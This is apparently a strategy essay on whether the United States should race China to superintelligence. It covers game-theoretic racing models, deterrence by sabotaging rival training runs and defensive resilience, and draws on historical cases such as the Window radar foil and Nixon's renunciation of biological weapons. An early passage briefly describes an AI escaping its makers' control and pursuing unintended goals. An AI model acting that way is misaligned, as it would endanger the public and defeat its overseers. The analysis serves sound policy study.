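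The American project would make war more likely, because China would see it as a threat to its survival. China might attack data centers or chip factories before the project succeeded, hoping to keep the fighting limited. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid this, and each has a problem. China might not understand what was at stake, but then the United States would have no rival to race. The United States might hide its progress, but a project of that size uses too much power and equipment to stay secret. Or China might expect to win, but the race would then be so close that neither side could spare any time for safety.

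AI Prospects' *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* gives the example of a losing state exploding a nuclear weapon high above the sea near its rival's coast. The explosion would wreck electronics for hundreds of kilometers without directly killing anyone, and the state would be gambling that its rival would not respond by bombing cities.

The United States could also lose control of its own AI. An AI able to defeat China's armed forces would be just as dangerous to Americans if it pursued goals its makers had not intended. To beat every rival, including those with slightly weaker AI, it would probably have to improve very fast, which would leave its makers little time to test whether their controls still worked.

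The last danger is that the few people who controlled such an AI might be able to stage a coup, because they would be far more powerful than everyone else in their own country, as well as foreign governments. Winning the race could therefore end democracy in a country that raced to save democracy from a Chinese dictatorship.

This argument is strong against someone confident of a decisive advantage, but weaker against a planner who wants a modest military lead. Katzke and Futerman accept this, and say that a general technological advantage does not require a race to superintelligence. Aschenbrenner could answer that he knows about the dangers and wants a long lead so that there is time to manage them. That is difficult with the present lead, because if the United States is seven months ahead and pauses for the six months he mentions, it has only one month left.

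Whether two rational governments could agree to stop depends on what each would gain by racing alone. Katzke and Futerman use these illustrative values:

| What the two states do | Value to each |
|---|---|
| Both hold back | 10 and 10 |
| One races, the other holds back | 2 for the racer, 0 for the other |
| Both race | 1 and 1 |

They call this a *trust dilemma*. Each state prefers to hold back if the other does, and to race if the other races. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11 percent chance that its rival will too. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, that threshold would rise to 50 percent. If racing alone were worth more than 10, each state would do better to race whatever the other did, which is the *prisoner's dilemma* that supporters of racing have in mind.

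Much of the dispute depends on how well a lone winner would fare. Katzke and Futerman think it would face nearly all the dangers of a race, and they want a treaty with inspections to show each side that the other is holding back. Aschenbrenner considers such a treaty unstable, because either side could break it and reach superintelligence before the other reacted.

### A model of racing and safety

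*Racing to the Precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, 2016) uses a mathematical model to explain why competitors might cut safety even though all of them fear a disaster. In the model, several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

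A team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* is *enmity*. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. A team that adds a little safety makes its own AI less likely to fail but makes itself less likely to win. With *n* teams, these effects balance when every team chooses

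*s* = μ/(*ne*)

or complete safety if the result is above 1. More teams or more enmity therefore mean less safety. A higher μ means more, because skill then decides the race more often and cutting corners helps less.

Now suppose that everyone knows all the capabilities. The leader can be only as careful as its lead allows:

leader's safety = (leader's capability − runner-up's capability)/*e*

again up to a limit of 1. If the leader were any more careful, the runner-up would rather take the risk of overtaking it. With μ set at 1, the average chance of disaster is:

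| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows the capabilities | Everyone knows them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 4 | 1 | 75% | 80% |

In the model, information increases the danger because teams that know they are close cut safety to almost nothing. This seems to conflict with the hope that openness will calm a race. Sarah Kreps, for instance, argues in Kreps and colleagues' collection that uncertainty about a rival's progress is the main source of instability. But the model concerns information about who is ahead, and inspections that confirm both sides have stopped would provide a different kind of information.

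The model gives some support to both sides of the argument about racing. In it, hostility and competition make an accident more likely, as the critics argue (premise 4), but a leader with a large lead has room to be careful, as Aschenbrenner argues.

The model is too simple for its percentages to be treated as forecasts. It assumes that one AI decides everything, that only the winner's precautions matter, and that making AI safer always slows development. The teams also choose only once and cannot negotiate or attack each other. In practice, a follower can steal an AI system, several countries can have dangerous AI at once, and a more reliable weapon may also be more useful.

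### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025 that governments use the threat of attack to keep any state from winning the AI race. They call the result *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one state seemed about to gain a monopoly on superintelligence, or to lose control of it, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might begin by secretly spoiling the training of a model and, if that failed, physically damage data centers. Since each state would know its rivals could do this, none would try for a monopoly.

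Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this situation is already emerging and could be stable if states manage it well. They want governments to make clear in advance how they would escalate, keep data centers away from cities, and let rivals see enough of what happens inside the data centers. An advantage of the proposal over a treaty is that it does not require states to trust each other's promises.

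The main objection is that the attacker would have to act before it could be sure it had a reason. Pimpale points out that sabotage works only early on, because a state with a large lead will already have trained the AI it needs. But early in a project, a training run that leads to superintelligence may look much like one for an ordinary commercial model. The attacker might therefore strike a harmless project or wait too long to stop a dangerous one.

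This makes MAIM different from nuclear deterrence, because a state threatens to attack first, based on intelligence about a rival's computers, rather than to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see. Sabotaging a training run might not provoke a military response, especially if the victim could not prove who did it. But a threat that nobody can trace is a poor deterrent, and Pimpale thinks that open attacks on data centers would probably start wars.

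Sabotage might not achieve much for long, either. Bombing Soviet laboratories in the 1940s would not have destroyed what the scientists knew. Similarly, an AI company that lost a data center would still have its researchers and methods, and perhaps copies of its models elsewhere. It would also have a strong reason to build the next data center underground.

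## What defensive mitigation is and why it may keep its value

An underground data center is an example of defensive mitigation. The rock above it protects the computers from a foreign missile or a terrorist's bomb, and will still do so after every other country has caught up in AI. According to premise 3, much mitigation keeps its value like this. The earlier worked example assumed that repairs would last 60 months, but how long they last depends on what a state buys and how attackers respond.

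### Five kinds of mitigation

| Kind | What it does | Military example | Civilian example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing weaknesses | Closes off a way to attack | Engineers fix a flaw in a missile battery's software | A hospital replaces computers that no longer get security updates |
| Detection | Gives warning in time to react | Radar stations watch for enemy aircraft | A bank's software flags unusual transfers |
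| Countermeasures | Make an attack less effective while it happens | Soldiers jam a drone's radio link | A company limits how many orders an AI agent can place in an hour |
| Dispersal and redundancy | Keep something working when part of the system fails | An army spreads its ammunition over many depots | A family keeps some money in an account that its AI agent cannot reach |
| Recovery | Restores what the attack damaged | Crews fill bomb craters in a runway | A city restores its records from backups |

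Dispersal, redundancy and recovery together make up resilience. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research organization RAND, Jackson (2026) recommends both the limit on orders and the separate bank account. He expects accidents with AI agents to become normal, so he wants people and companies to be able to cope when an agent fails.

Combining different kinds of mitigation reduces losses more than using one alone. Suppose a power company has a 10 percent chance each year of an attack that shuts it down for 30 days, an average loss of three days a year. If the company repairs enough flaws to halve the chance, or learns to recover in half the time, the average loss falls to a day and a half. If it does both, the loss falls to three-quarters of a day.

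### How mitigation differs from other ways of staying safe

Deterrence fails if the attacker does not believe the threat of punishment, expects to remain anonymous or did not mean to cause harm. Mitigation reduces the damage in all of these cases. It can also discourage attackers by reducing what they expect to gain. In one simulation in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026), a defender that could invest only in finding flaws had to spend 3.40 units to make an attack not worth attempting, compared with 2.58 units if it could also invest in faster repair.

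Arms control limits what a rival builds or does, so it needs the rival's agreement, but a government can take a defensive measure such as backing up its records on its own.

Active defenses, such as missiles that shoot down other missiles, also reduce harm. But the defender uses up at least one interceptor for each missile it stops, so the attacker can respond by firing more. A software repair, however, blocks every attack that relies on the same flaw, no matter how many times the attacker tries. Jamming is between the two, since one jammer can stop many drones until the enemy changes the drones' radios.

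### Why it may outlast a lead

Most mitigation works even if no one knows who the attacker is. Jackson considers this a major advantage with AI, because a government may not be able to tell whether a foreign state, a criminal or a malfunctioning AI agent has caused a power cut. Some measures are useful even if no attack comes. Preparing for an engineered disease, for example, also helps against natural ones.

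A country also does not need to be ahead to use mitigation. Protection against a weapon becomes most useful when the country's lead ends and its rival has the weapon too. The most durable measures may be those that limit how much damage any attack can do. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) gives secure backups, manual controls and paper ballots as examples. Even a much better AI model would not let a hacker change the votes on paper ballots in a locked box.

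Lohn notes that when one defender discovers a flaw or a new method of attack, others can quickly get the information, often through automatic updates. Attackers share tools too, but defenders read the same forums and can prepare for whatever they find there. Even rivals can benefit from the same repair if they use the same software. This is a drawback for a government that also spies, because a repair that protects its own power stations may also block its access to a rival's.

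Finally, mitigation can reduce what an enemy gains by striking first. If a surprise attack could destroy 80 percent of a country's missiles, both sides would have a strong reason to shoot early in a crisis. If the country hides and moves its missiles so that an attack would destroy only 10 percent, both have less reason to shoot early.

### The security dilemma and the offense-defense balance

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) illustrates the dilemma with Britain and Germany before the First World War. Britain needed a strong navy to protect its trade, but the same navy could seize Germany's colonies and stop German trade. The navy that made Britain safer therefore made Germany less safe, whatever the British intended.

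Jervis's version of the trust dilemma is a stag hunt, which fails if any hunter leaves his post to catch a rabbit. A hunter who will starve without food that day is likely to go for the rabbit, even if he prefers venison and trusts his companions. A well-fed hunter can risk staying at his post.

A state that can survive a surprise attack or a broken agreement does not have to react to the first unclear sign of danger. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was safe on its island and could take a relaxed view of trouble in continental Europe. Austria, surrounded by strong powers, claimed a right to interfere in its neighbors' affairs. In the American debate over the hydrogen bomb, opponents of a crash program thought the United States was secure enough to cope if the Soviet Union got the bomb first, while supporters expected catastrophe. If mitigation makes it less dangerous to come second, it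 weakens one of the main reasons to race.

The severity of the security dilemma depends partly on the *offense-defense balance*. In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, Glaser and Kaufmann (1998) express this balance as the ratio of the cost of attacking successfully to the cost of defending against the attack. If an attacker needs forces worth $3 million to overcome defenses worth $1 million, the ratio is three to one in the defender's favor. Critics say nobody can measure this, but Glaser and Kaufmann think the critics exaggerate the difficulty.

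Jervis shows how the balance between offense and defense affects an arms race. If each state can offset a dollar of its rival's new forces by spending 50 cents, a $100 million increase by one leads the other to add $50 million, the first to respond with $25 million, and so on. Their combined spending levels off after rising by $200 million. If offsetting a dollar costs $1.20, the increases go from $100 million to $120 million to $144 million and keep growing.

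Beliefs about the balance between offense and defense also matter. In 1914, European leaders thought that whoever attacked first would gain a decisive advantage, so they hurried to attack. But trenches and machine guns favored the defender. Jervis thinks that if the leaders had known this, they would have rushed to their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory.

Mitigation that only partly closes the gap between attack and defense could leave states worse off if attack starts out far ahead. In the model in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, states do best when defense has a large advantage and worst when attack has a moderate one. With a moderate attack advantage, states need big forces to deter an attack, and any wars are large. When attack has a large advantage, wars are likely but tend to be short and less costly.

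### What happens when both sides spend more

The balance can also change with how much both sides spend. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, explain this with a wall along a border. A wall that covers half the border does little good, because the attacker can go around it, but one that covers all of it may be far more than twice as useful. France's Maginot Line, for example, did not cover the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany exploited the gap in 1940.

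They apply the same idea to software flaws. Suppose a program has *N* flaws. The attacker has enough time and skill to find *A* of them, and the defender enough to find and repair *D*. If each side finds flaws at random, the attacker can expect to end up with this many that the defender has missed:

usable flaws = *A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N*

Neither *A* nor *D* can be greater than *N*. With 100 flaws, the results are:

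| Flaws the defender finds | Usable flaws if the attacker makes an equal effort | Usable flaws if the attacker makes twice the effort |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 18 |
| 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 90 | 9 | 10 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

When both sides put more effort into finding flaws, the attacker benefits at first because the two sides mostly find different ones. Later the defender benefits because it has found nearly all of them. Eventually, the attacker gets nothing even with twice the effort. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a model of ground invasions, where a small defending army leaves gaps but a large one can hold the whole front.

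The pattern holds only if the defender can cover every route, full coverage of a route stops an attack there, and programmers do not add new flaws faster than defenders find old ones. If both sides use similar AI tools, they may tend to find the same flaws, which would help the defender sooner.

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that the defender's later advantage also depends on companies investing in security. Leading technology companies probably will, but in this model an attacker can use every flaw it finds in an organization that repairs nothing. Better tools therefore don't protect a small hospital that never installs the repairs.

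### AI and cyber defense

Lohn collects nine arguments that cyberspace favors attackers and nine that it favors defenders, then considers how AI might change each one. He lists 44 likely effects and concludes that no single answer covers them all. If expert-level AI became widely available, a small water company could protect its systems about as well as a large bank does now. AI could also let attackers launch more attacks and finish them sooner, which would give defenders less time to notice them.

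AI could weaken resilience too. Lohn gives the example of a self-driving car without a steering wheel, which nobody can steer if hackers take over the software. Even where manual controls remain, people may forget how to use them, so the water company's plan to run its pumps by hand keeps its value only if the staff still practice it.

Attackers also adapt to new defenses. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, builds a mathematical model in which an attacker's AI does two things. It makes attacks stronger, and it finds ways around the defenses already in place. If an attack would succeed half the time before either side used AI, a simplified version of his formula is

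chance of success = *h*/(*h* + 1 + *δd*)

Here *h* is the strength of the attack, *d* is the defender's investment in AI, and *δ* is how well that investment works. At the start, *h* is 1 and *d* is 0. If the defender invests 4 units and *δ* is 1, the attack's chance of success falls from 50 percent to 17 percent. If the attacker then doubles the strength of the attack, the chance rises to 29 percent. If the attacker also learns to evade half of the defense, the chance rises to 40 percent.

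In this example, the attacker recovers much of what it had lost, but the defense is still worth having because the stronger attack would succeed 67 percent of the time without it. Bono also finds that the more a defender invests, the more an attacker gains by learning to evade the defenses, so large investments may achieve less than planners expect.

His main result concerns defenders with many systems to protect. If analysts can handle only a fixed number of warnings, each additional system gets less of their attention. But a warning from one system can help them spot an attack on another. Bono measures this effect with a number *γ*, which is 0 if warnings help only the system they come from and 1 if they help all systems equally. He then compares how much a little extra AI effort helps each side:

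attacker's benefit ÷ defender's benefit = *rN*/(1 + *γ*(*N* − 1))

*N* is the number of systems, and *r* is the ratio when there is only one. A result above 1 favors the attacker. If *r* is 0.5, the ratios at the start of the contest are:

| Number of systems | *γ* = 0 | *γ* = 0.5 | *γ* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.91 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.99 | 0.5 |

With 100 systems and no connection between their warnings, extra effort helps the attacker 50 times as much as the defender. If analysts can combine the warnings even halfway, the defender keeps a slight advantage. These results come from an idealized model. The problem is smaller if software can process most warnings automatically.

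Bono argues that organizations could gain even more by pooling their warnings, but will probably do too little of it, because each company bears the cost of sharing its information while most of the benefit goes to others. Companies may also spend too much on private protection that only diverts attackers to other targets. He bases these two claims on general economic reasoning, not on his model. If he is right, a government can get more protection for its money by paying for shared detection, which is the purpose of the warning center in the White House plan.

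### How a runner-up could overtake the winner

Jackson argues that mitigation could also help a country win the longer competition. He compares the race to develop advanced AI to a sprint, followed by a marathon in which countries use the technology. Each country gains from using AI but also suffers losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. The country that accumulates the largest net benefit (its gains minus its losses) wins the marathon.

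In his illustration, the runner-up gets the technology later but loses 5 percent less to AI incidents each year. He gives no figures for the gains, so the ones here are invented. The winner gains 100 a year and loses 90, a net 10. The runner-up starts a year and a half later and also gains 100 a year, but loses only 85.5, a net 14.5. Its total passes the winner's about 4.8 years after the winner started, when each has accumulated about 48. If the runner-up starts only seven months after the winner, its total passes the winner's less than two years after the winner started.

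The result depends on how large the losses are. With the same gains, the same delay of a year and a half and the same 5 percent advantage:

| Winner's yearly losses | Winner's yearly net benefit | Runner-up's yearly net benefit | Runner-up passes the winner after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 81 | 121.5 years |
| 50 | 50 | 52.5 | 31.5 years |
| 90 | 10 | 14.5 | 4.8 years |

If the winner loses 103 a year, it falls further behind every year, while the runner-up makes a small profit. A slight advantage in resilience can therefore decide the marathon if AI does almost as much harm as good, but it hardly matters if AI is mostly beneficial. Jackson thinks incidents so far have done fairly little harm, which is closer to the first row. He suggests that a late starter might also learn from the winner's mistakes and have less development debt.

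The model covers only harm from AI incidents. It leaves out coercion, so the winner never uses its lead to threaten or disarm the runner-up or to seize territory. Jackson also sets aside the possibility of a huge and lasting first-mover advantage, and holds the losses constant for simplicity. He therefore can't use the model to rebut someone who wants to race because they fear losing a war.

It does bear on premise 4. Many of the measures Jackson recommends concern how people use AI, not how companies build it, so they need not slow its development. A power company can keep its manual controls while an AI laboratory trains a new model as fast as it can. To that extent, a state can race and mitigate at the same time, and must choose between them only where they need the same money or experts.

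### When defenses provoke a rival or cost too much

Anti-missile systems are the best-known example of defenses that led to more weapons. MIRVs appealed to American planners partly because they could overwhelm Soviet missile defenses. Garfinkel and Dafoe's analysis suggests why missile defense is so difficult. If a defender has one interceptor for each missile, and each interceptor works 80 percent of the time, two out of ten missiles get through, or 20 out of 100, so more missiles hit as both sides spend more. The defender probably can't stop all of these by firing more interceptors, because interceptors fired too close together would interfere with each other.

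Jervis explains why a rival would respond even to an imperfect system. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side being able to destroy the other's cities. A country that could protect its cities could attack without fearing retaliation, so building defenses for them looks like preparation for an attack. This was one reason for the treaty that limited anti-missile systems. Some supporters of arms control opposed defending cities but favored defending missile silos, because missiles that survive an attack can be used to retaliate.

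This objection is strongest against active defenses, but Jervis applies it to passive protection of cities too. Shelters for the whole population could alarm a nuclear rival if they worked. Backups at a water company are much less threatening, because they would not save the country from a nuclear attack.

Outside nuclear strategy, it can be hard to tell defense from offense. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft missiles, which seem purely defensive, to protect its troops. In 1936, the German foreign minister expected that new forts on Germany's western border would keep France from helping countries in Central Europe. A government that spends heavily on protecting its power grid might likewise be preparing for retaliation after its own attack. *When Does Competition Become Conflict?* (Blagden, 2021) explains that some theorists doubt a state can ever prove its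 peaceful intentions by choosing defensive forces, because an aggressor has good reason to hide its plans.

Jervis accepts that the line between offense and defense is often unclear but thinks some measures are clearly defensive. Russia built its railways with a wider gauge than its neighbors used, which made it harder for an invader to bring supplies and harder for Russia to invade its neighbors. A rival has little reason to fear a measure like this. Searching for software flaws is more ambiguous, because a government can either repair a flaw it finds or keep it secret to use in an attack. Publishing the repair removes that doubt, at least for that flaw.

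Defense can also cost much more than attack and still be worth buying. If a $1 million attack has a one in five chance of causing $100 million of damage, preventing it is worth up to $20 million. The attacker gains the advantage if it can repeat the attack cheaply while the defender has to pay again each time, as with interceptors. A repair that blocks all later attempts avoids this repeated expense until the attacker finds another flaw.

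Biological attacks may be harder to defend against, even for the country with the better AI. According to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), even a very capable AI model for predicting proteins might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model. Jackson thinks resilience would be critical in an AI-enabled biological attack, because a country would have to get through the first phase of the outbreak before other responses were ready.

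## Three historical cases of putting defense first

Governments have sometimes held back a new capability, or spent money on protection, because they expected a rival to have the same capability soon. Britain withheld a way of confusing radar in 1942, and the United States gave up biological weapons in 1969. In the early 1950s, American planners found that protecting their bombers on the ground mattered more than basing them close to their targets. Historians now know enough about these decisions to compare what officials feared with what happened.

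### Radar-confusing foil

"Window" was the British code name for strips of paper with metal on one side. Radar detects aircraft by the radio waves they reflect, and a strip half as long as those waves reflects them very strongly for its size. Germany's Würzburg radars, which aimed anti-aircraft guns and guided night fighters, used waves about 54 centimeters long, so the British cut strips of about 27 centimeters. Churchill (1950), in *"Window" Reduces Bomber Losses*, explained that a bundle weighing a few pounds would flutter down in a cloud that gave almost the same echo as a bomber. If 700 bombers each dropped one bundle a minute, they would create 42,000 false echoes an hour. A radar operator could in principle pick out the real aircraft, because they moved at hundreds of miles an hour while the strips drifted with the wind. But he had only a few minutes to do it.

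Churchill's scientific adviser, Frederick Lindemann (later Lord Cherwell), had the idea in 1937. Trials succeeded early in 1942, and in April the heads of the armed services approved it. According to the official history by Webster and Frankland (1961), *The Strategic Air Offensive Against Germany 1939-1945*, Cherwell himself then pointed out that the strips would affect radar in night fighters as well as radar that aimed guns. If German bombers copied the trick, British night fighters might not find them. The chiefs withdrew their approval.

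They did not keep the secret well. Window was common gossip in the Royal Air Force, and the Daily Mirror printed a cartoon about it. By the end of October 1942, British intelligence was "certain" that the Germans understood the principle. The scientist Henry Tizard thought this settled the matter, but the head of Fighter Command still feared for his night fighters, and Bomber Command's representative did not press for the foil. In April 1943, officials learned that factories had made too little of it, in the wrong size, but still agreed to recommend its use from 1 May. The service chiefs then delayed it again to protect the invasion of Sicily. At the final meeting on 15 July, the minister in charge of civil defense still worried about new raids on British cities. Churchill took responsibility for the decision, and crews first dropped Window on the night of 24 July, over Hamburg, about 16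 months after the original approval.

Bomber Command's losses fell sharply, but not for long:

| Attack | Share of bombers lost |
|---|---|
| Last six heavy attacks on Hamburg before Window | 6.1% |
| Hamburg, 24 July 1943 | 1.5% |
| Hamburg, 27 July | 2.2% |
| Hamburg, 29 July | 3.5% |
| Hamburg, 2 August | 4.0% |
| Berlin, 31 August | 7.6% |
| Berlin, 3 September | 6.3% |

The Hamburg figures are from Webster and Frankland, and those for Berlin are from *Into the Electronic Age, Hamburg and After*, a chapter of the Canadian official history. Losses over Berlin would probably have been higher in any case, because it lies much deeper inside Germany. But the Germans had clearly adapted. By the second Hamburg raid, three nights after the first, ground controllers had stopped trying to guide each fighter to one bomber. They broadcast the course and height of the whole bomber stream, and pilots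 searched for targets by eye. Over Berlin, fighters attacked bombers they could see against the light of the fires, and German aircraft dropped flares from above to light up more.

### The same invention in Germany and Japan

Germany had also invented the foil, under the name Düppel. Churchill learned after the war that Hermann Göring, head of the German air force, had seen the danger it posed to German defenses, impounded the papers on it and forbidden anyone to mention it. Some work on the problem continued despite the order. According to a German wartime timeline in *Düppel considerations*, officials called for countermeasures in October 1942. In January 1943, a test station suggested using the Doppler effect, the change in an echo's frequency when the target is moving, to separate fast aircraft from drifting foil. Engineers demonstrated a working version on 10 August, 17 days after the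 first Hamburg raid. Price (1985), in *The Evolution of Electronic Warfare Equipment and Techniques in the USA*, found that such devices were in large-scale use by November. Germany had used part of its time to prepare, but too slowly to protect Hamburg.

Once the secret was out, German bombers began dropping the foil almost immediately, in the Mediterranean from the first week of August 1943 and over Britain that autumn and the following spring. They had some success, notably in a raid on the Italian port of Bari in December 1943. But Price notes that in the Mediterranean the Germans rarely sent more than 20 bombers at a time, too few to fill the sky with foil, and Allied night fighters kept shooting them down.

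Japan developed a third version, *giman-shi* or "deceiving paper", and first used it in the autumn of 1943. It had the same difficulty with numbers. In November 1944, a handful of Japanese bombers dropped foil near Chengkung in China, although the Allies had no radar there.

### Whether the delay was a mistake

The service chiefs calculated in July 1943 that Window would have saved 286 bombers and their crews since 1 April. A heavy bomber carried seven men, so that is about 2,000 men, some of whom survived as prisoners. Charles Portal, the head of the Royal Air Force, estimated that Window would have saved 230 British bombers, while the Germans might have saved 16 of theirs by copying the foil. On these figures, the delay did very little to protect Britain and led to the loss of more than 200 bombers and their crews.

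The estimate of 286 is probably too high. It is exactly a third of the 858 bombers that Britain lost in the period, so it rests on the assumption that Window would have kept preventing a third of all losses. In the four months after Window's introduction, Bomber Command lost 4.1 percent of the aircraft it sent on major raids against Germany, compared with 4.7 percent in the previous campaign. At the older rate, it would have lost about 800 aircraft instead of 695. Webster and Frankland believe that losses would have risen without Window, so Window probably saved more than these 100 or so aircraft, but not necessarily a third of all losses. Churchill's claim that losses fell to nearly half "for some months" fits the Hamburg raids better than the whole campaign.

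Using Window earlier would also have led the Germans to start looking for a countermeasure earlier, when Britain had less to gain from the surprise. At the beginning of 1943, Bomber Command had just over 500 aircraft available with crews on an average day. It sent 791 to Hamburg on the first night it used Window.

Churchill thought Britain had released the foil "at about the right time", because nobody could be sure how strong the German bombers were. That is a fair defense of the decision in April 1942, but a much weaker one after October, when British intelligence knew the secret was out. By June 1943, the Air Ministry estimated that Germany could send only 10 to 15 long-range bombers against Britain on an ordinary night. According to Churchill, countermeasures to protect British radar got the highest priority only that month. Britain had therefore spent most of the delay without using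 the foil or urgently preparing defenses against it.

Window is good evidence for premise 1, since several countries had the same idea within a few years. But it does not show that a country should hold back whatever its rival could copy. Withholding the foil did not help British night fighters find German bombers, and once a rival has the idea, only a countermeasure can do that. The foil also stayed useful after its first surprise, because a thick enough cloud could still swamp the improved German radars. Smithsonian magazine's *Fred Whipple Figured Out How to Hide Airplanes From Enemy Radar* (2023) gives an estimate that the American version saved 600 heavy-bomber crews in Europe.

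Window helped Bomber Command attack Hamburg repeatedly with few losses of its own. The raids killed about 40,000 civilians, whom a count of aircrews leaves out.

### Giving up germ weapons

In the summer of 1963, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson took a temporary job at the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. The agency asked him to work on nuclear weapons in Europe, but he knew nothing about them, so he chose biological weapons. In Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, he recalls a visit to Fort Detrick, the army's center for germ warfare. A colonel showed him a seven-story building with fake windows, where the army made anthrax spores in a 10,000-gallon tank. When Meselson asked why, the colonel said anthrax would be cheaper than nuclear weapons.

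Meselson thought the low cost of anthrax weapons was the best reason not to make them. Nuclear weapons needed huge factories, so few countries could afford them. The United States was already ahead in nuclear weapons and could destroy any enemy without anthrax. But if it showed the world how to make a weapon of similar power for far less money, much poorer countries could threaten it. Meselson compared germ weapons to hydrogen bombs at a dollar apiece, and argued that it was in America's interest to keep such powerful weapons "so expensive that nobody could afford them but us".

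The argument depends on the leader making it easier for others to follow. Matthews's Harvard Crimson article *Meselson Says U.S. Policy Spurs Propagation of Biological Weaponry* reports a talk in which Meselson said that the American program could only encourage other countries to start their own. He also doubted that defense would keep up. An attacker could choose from an almost unlimited number of germs, so a separate defense against each would be extremely difficult to develop. Gas masks and detectors were more practical because one device could deal with many germs. Part of his case for restraint was therefore that mitigation was weak, the opposite of premise 3.

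Meselson's chance came when President Nixon made Henry Kissinger, Meselson's friend from Harvard, his national security adviser, and Kissinger asked Meselson for papers on the subject. On 25 November 1969, Nixon renounced all deadly and incapacitating biological weapons and asked the Pentagon how to dispose of its stocks (Nixon, 1969, *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*). He limited research to defense, including immunization and ways to control the spread of disease, and noted that this work could also help against natural epidemics. He also backed a British proposal for a treaty.

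It is hard to tell how much Meselson's argument about cost influenced Nixon. Publicly, he said that germ weapons could have "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences", and did not mention that they were cheap. A few months later, he had to decide about toxins, which are poisons that living things produce but chemists can sometimes make. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep them as an option, but Nixon gave them up entirely. Kissinger later told Meselson that the only part of his paper that had mattered to the president was a section on the president's authority and credibility.

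The decision cost the United States little, since it kept its nuclear weapons and its defensive research.

### The Soviet program

The treaty that followed, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, bans the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its own program, partly behind a civilian organization called Biopreparat. Tens of thousands of people worked on weapons using anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases. In 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible, and Meselson then led the scientists who traced the deaths to the plant.

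Meselson had suggested in the 1960s that if the United States moved toward limits, other countries might expect a treaty and spend less on research. The Soviet government instead spent more after the treaty was agreed, which is strong evidence against assuming that a rival will copy restraint as readily as it copies weapons. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the Soviet program who moved to the United States in 1992, later wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's announcement. They could not check it, because the treaty did not provide for inspections. Meselson took part in later talks on adding them, which collapsed after the United States withdrew. He blames an association of drug companies that opposed visits to factories, although the head of Merck told him he would have welcomed such visits.

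Meselson's argument about cheap weapons holds up better, because it concerned countries that could not afford a nuclear arsenal, and the Soviet Union already had a huge one. American biological weapons would not have protected anyone from Soviet ones. The United States could threaten nuclear retaliation without them, and only vaccines, masks, detectors and hospitals could reduce the number of deaths. The Soviet program therefore made defensive research more valuable than it seemed in 1969, but Americans who trusted the treaty might see less need to pay for it.

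### Bombers on the ground

The third case concerns protection in the ordinary sense. In 1951, the US Air Force asked RAND where to base its nuclear bombers. The usual approach was to look for bases close to enemy targets, because shorter flights are cheaper and need less fuel. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter led RAND's study, *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954), which also considered what the enemy could do to each base.

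The Air Force's plan for 1956 included about 1,600 medium bombers, which would wait at 30 bases in the United States and move to about 70 bases overseas when war began. Wohlstetter and colleagues estimated that a surprise attack with 120 Soviet atomic bombs could destroy 75 to 85 percent of the bombers before they left home, leaving about 240 to 400. If the crews had enough warning to fly the bombers away, the loss would be below 20 percent, leaving nearly 1,300. Bombers that reached the overseas bases would be in even more danger, because Soviet aircraft were close by and warning times were very short.

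They compared several systems by cost as well as safety:

| System | Main advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Bombers fight from overseas bases | Short flights to targets | Soviet bombers are also close |
| Bombers stay in the US and refuel in the air | Bases are far from the enemy | One campaign costs 3.2 times as much as with refueling on the ground |
| Bombers stay in the US and stop overseas only to refuel | Little time at exposed bases, at moderate cost | Home bases still need good warning |

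Wohlstetter and colleagues preferred the last system. Operating a bomber group from overseas added more than 50 percent to its peacetime cost, while a refueling base added about 15 percent to its cost over three years. They also recommended more radar and an automatic order to evacuate when too many unidentified aircraft appeared. This order would be separate from any order to attack, so commanders could save the bombers without starting a war.

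Protecting bombers was a good investment because it reduced the number a country needed. If an attack destroys 80 percent of the bombers, a country needs 5,000 to be sure that 1,000 survive. If warning cuts the loss to 20 percent, it needs only 1,250. The safer system could therefore also do the most damage to the Soviet Union, so the Air Force, which was already moving toward it, did not have to choose between defense and striking power. That striking power might have worried Soviet planners.

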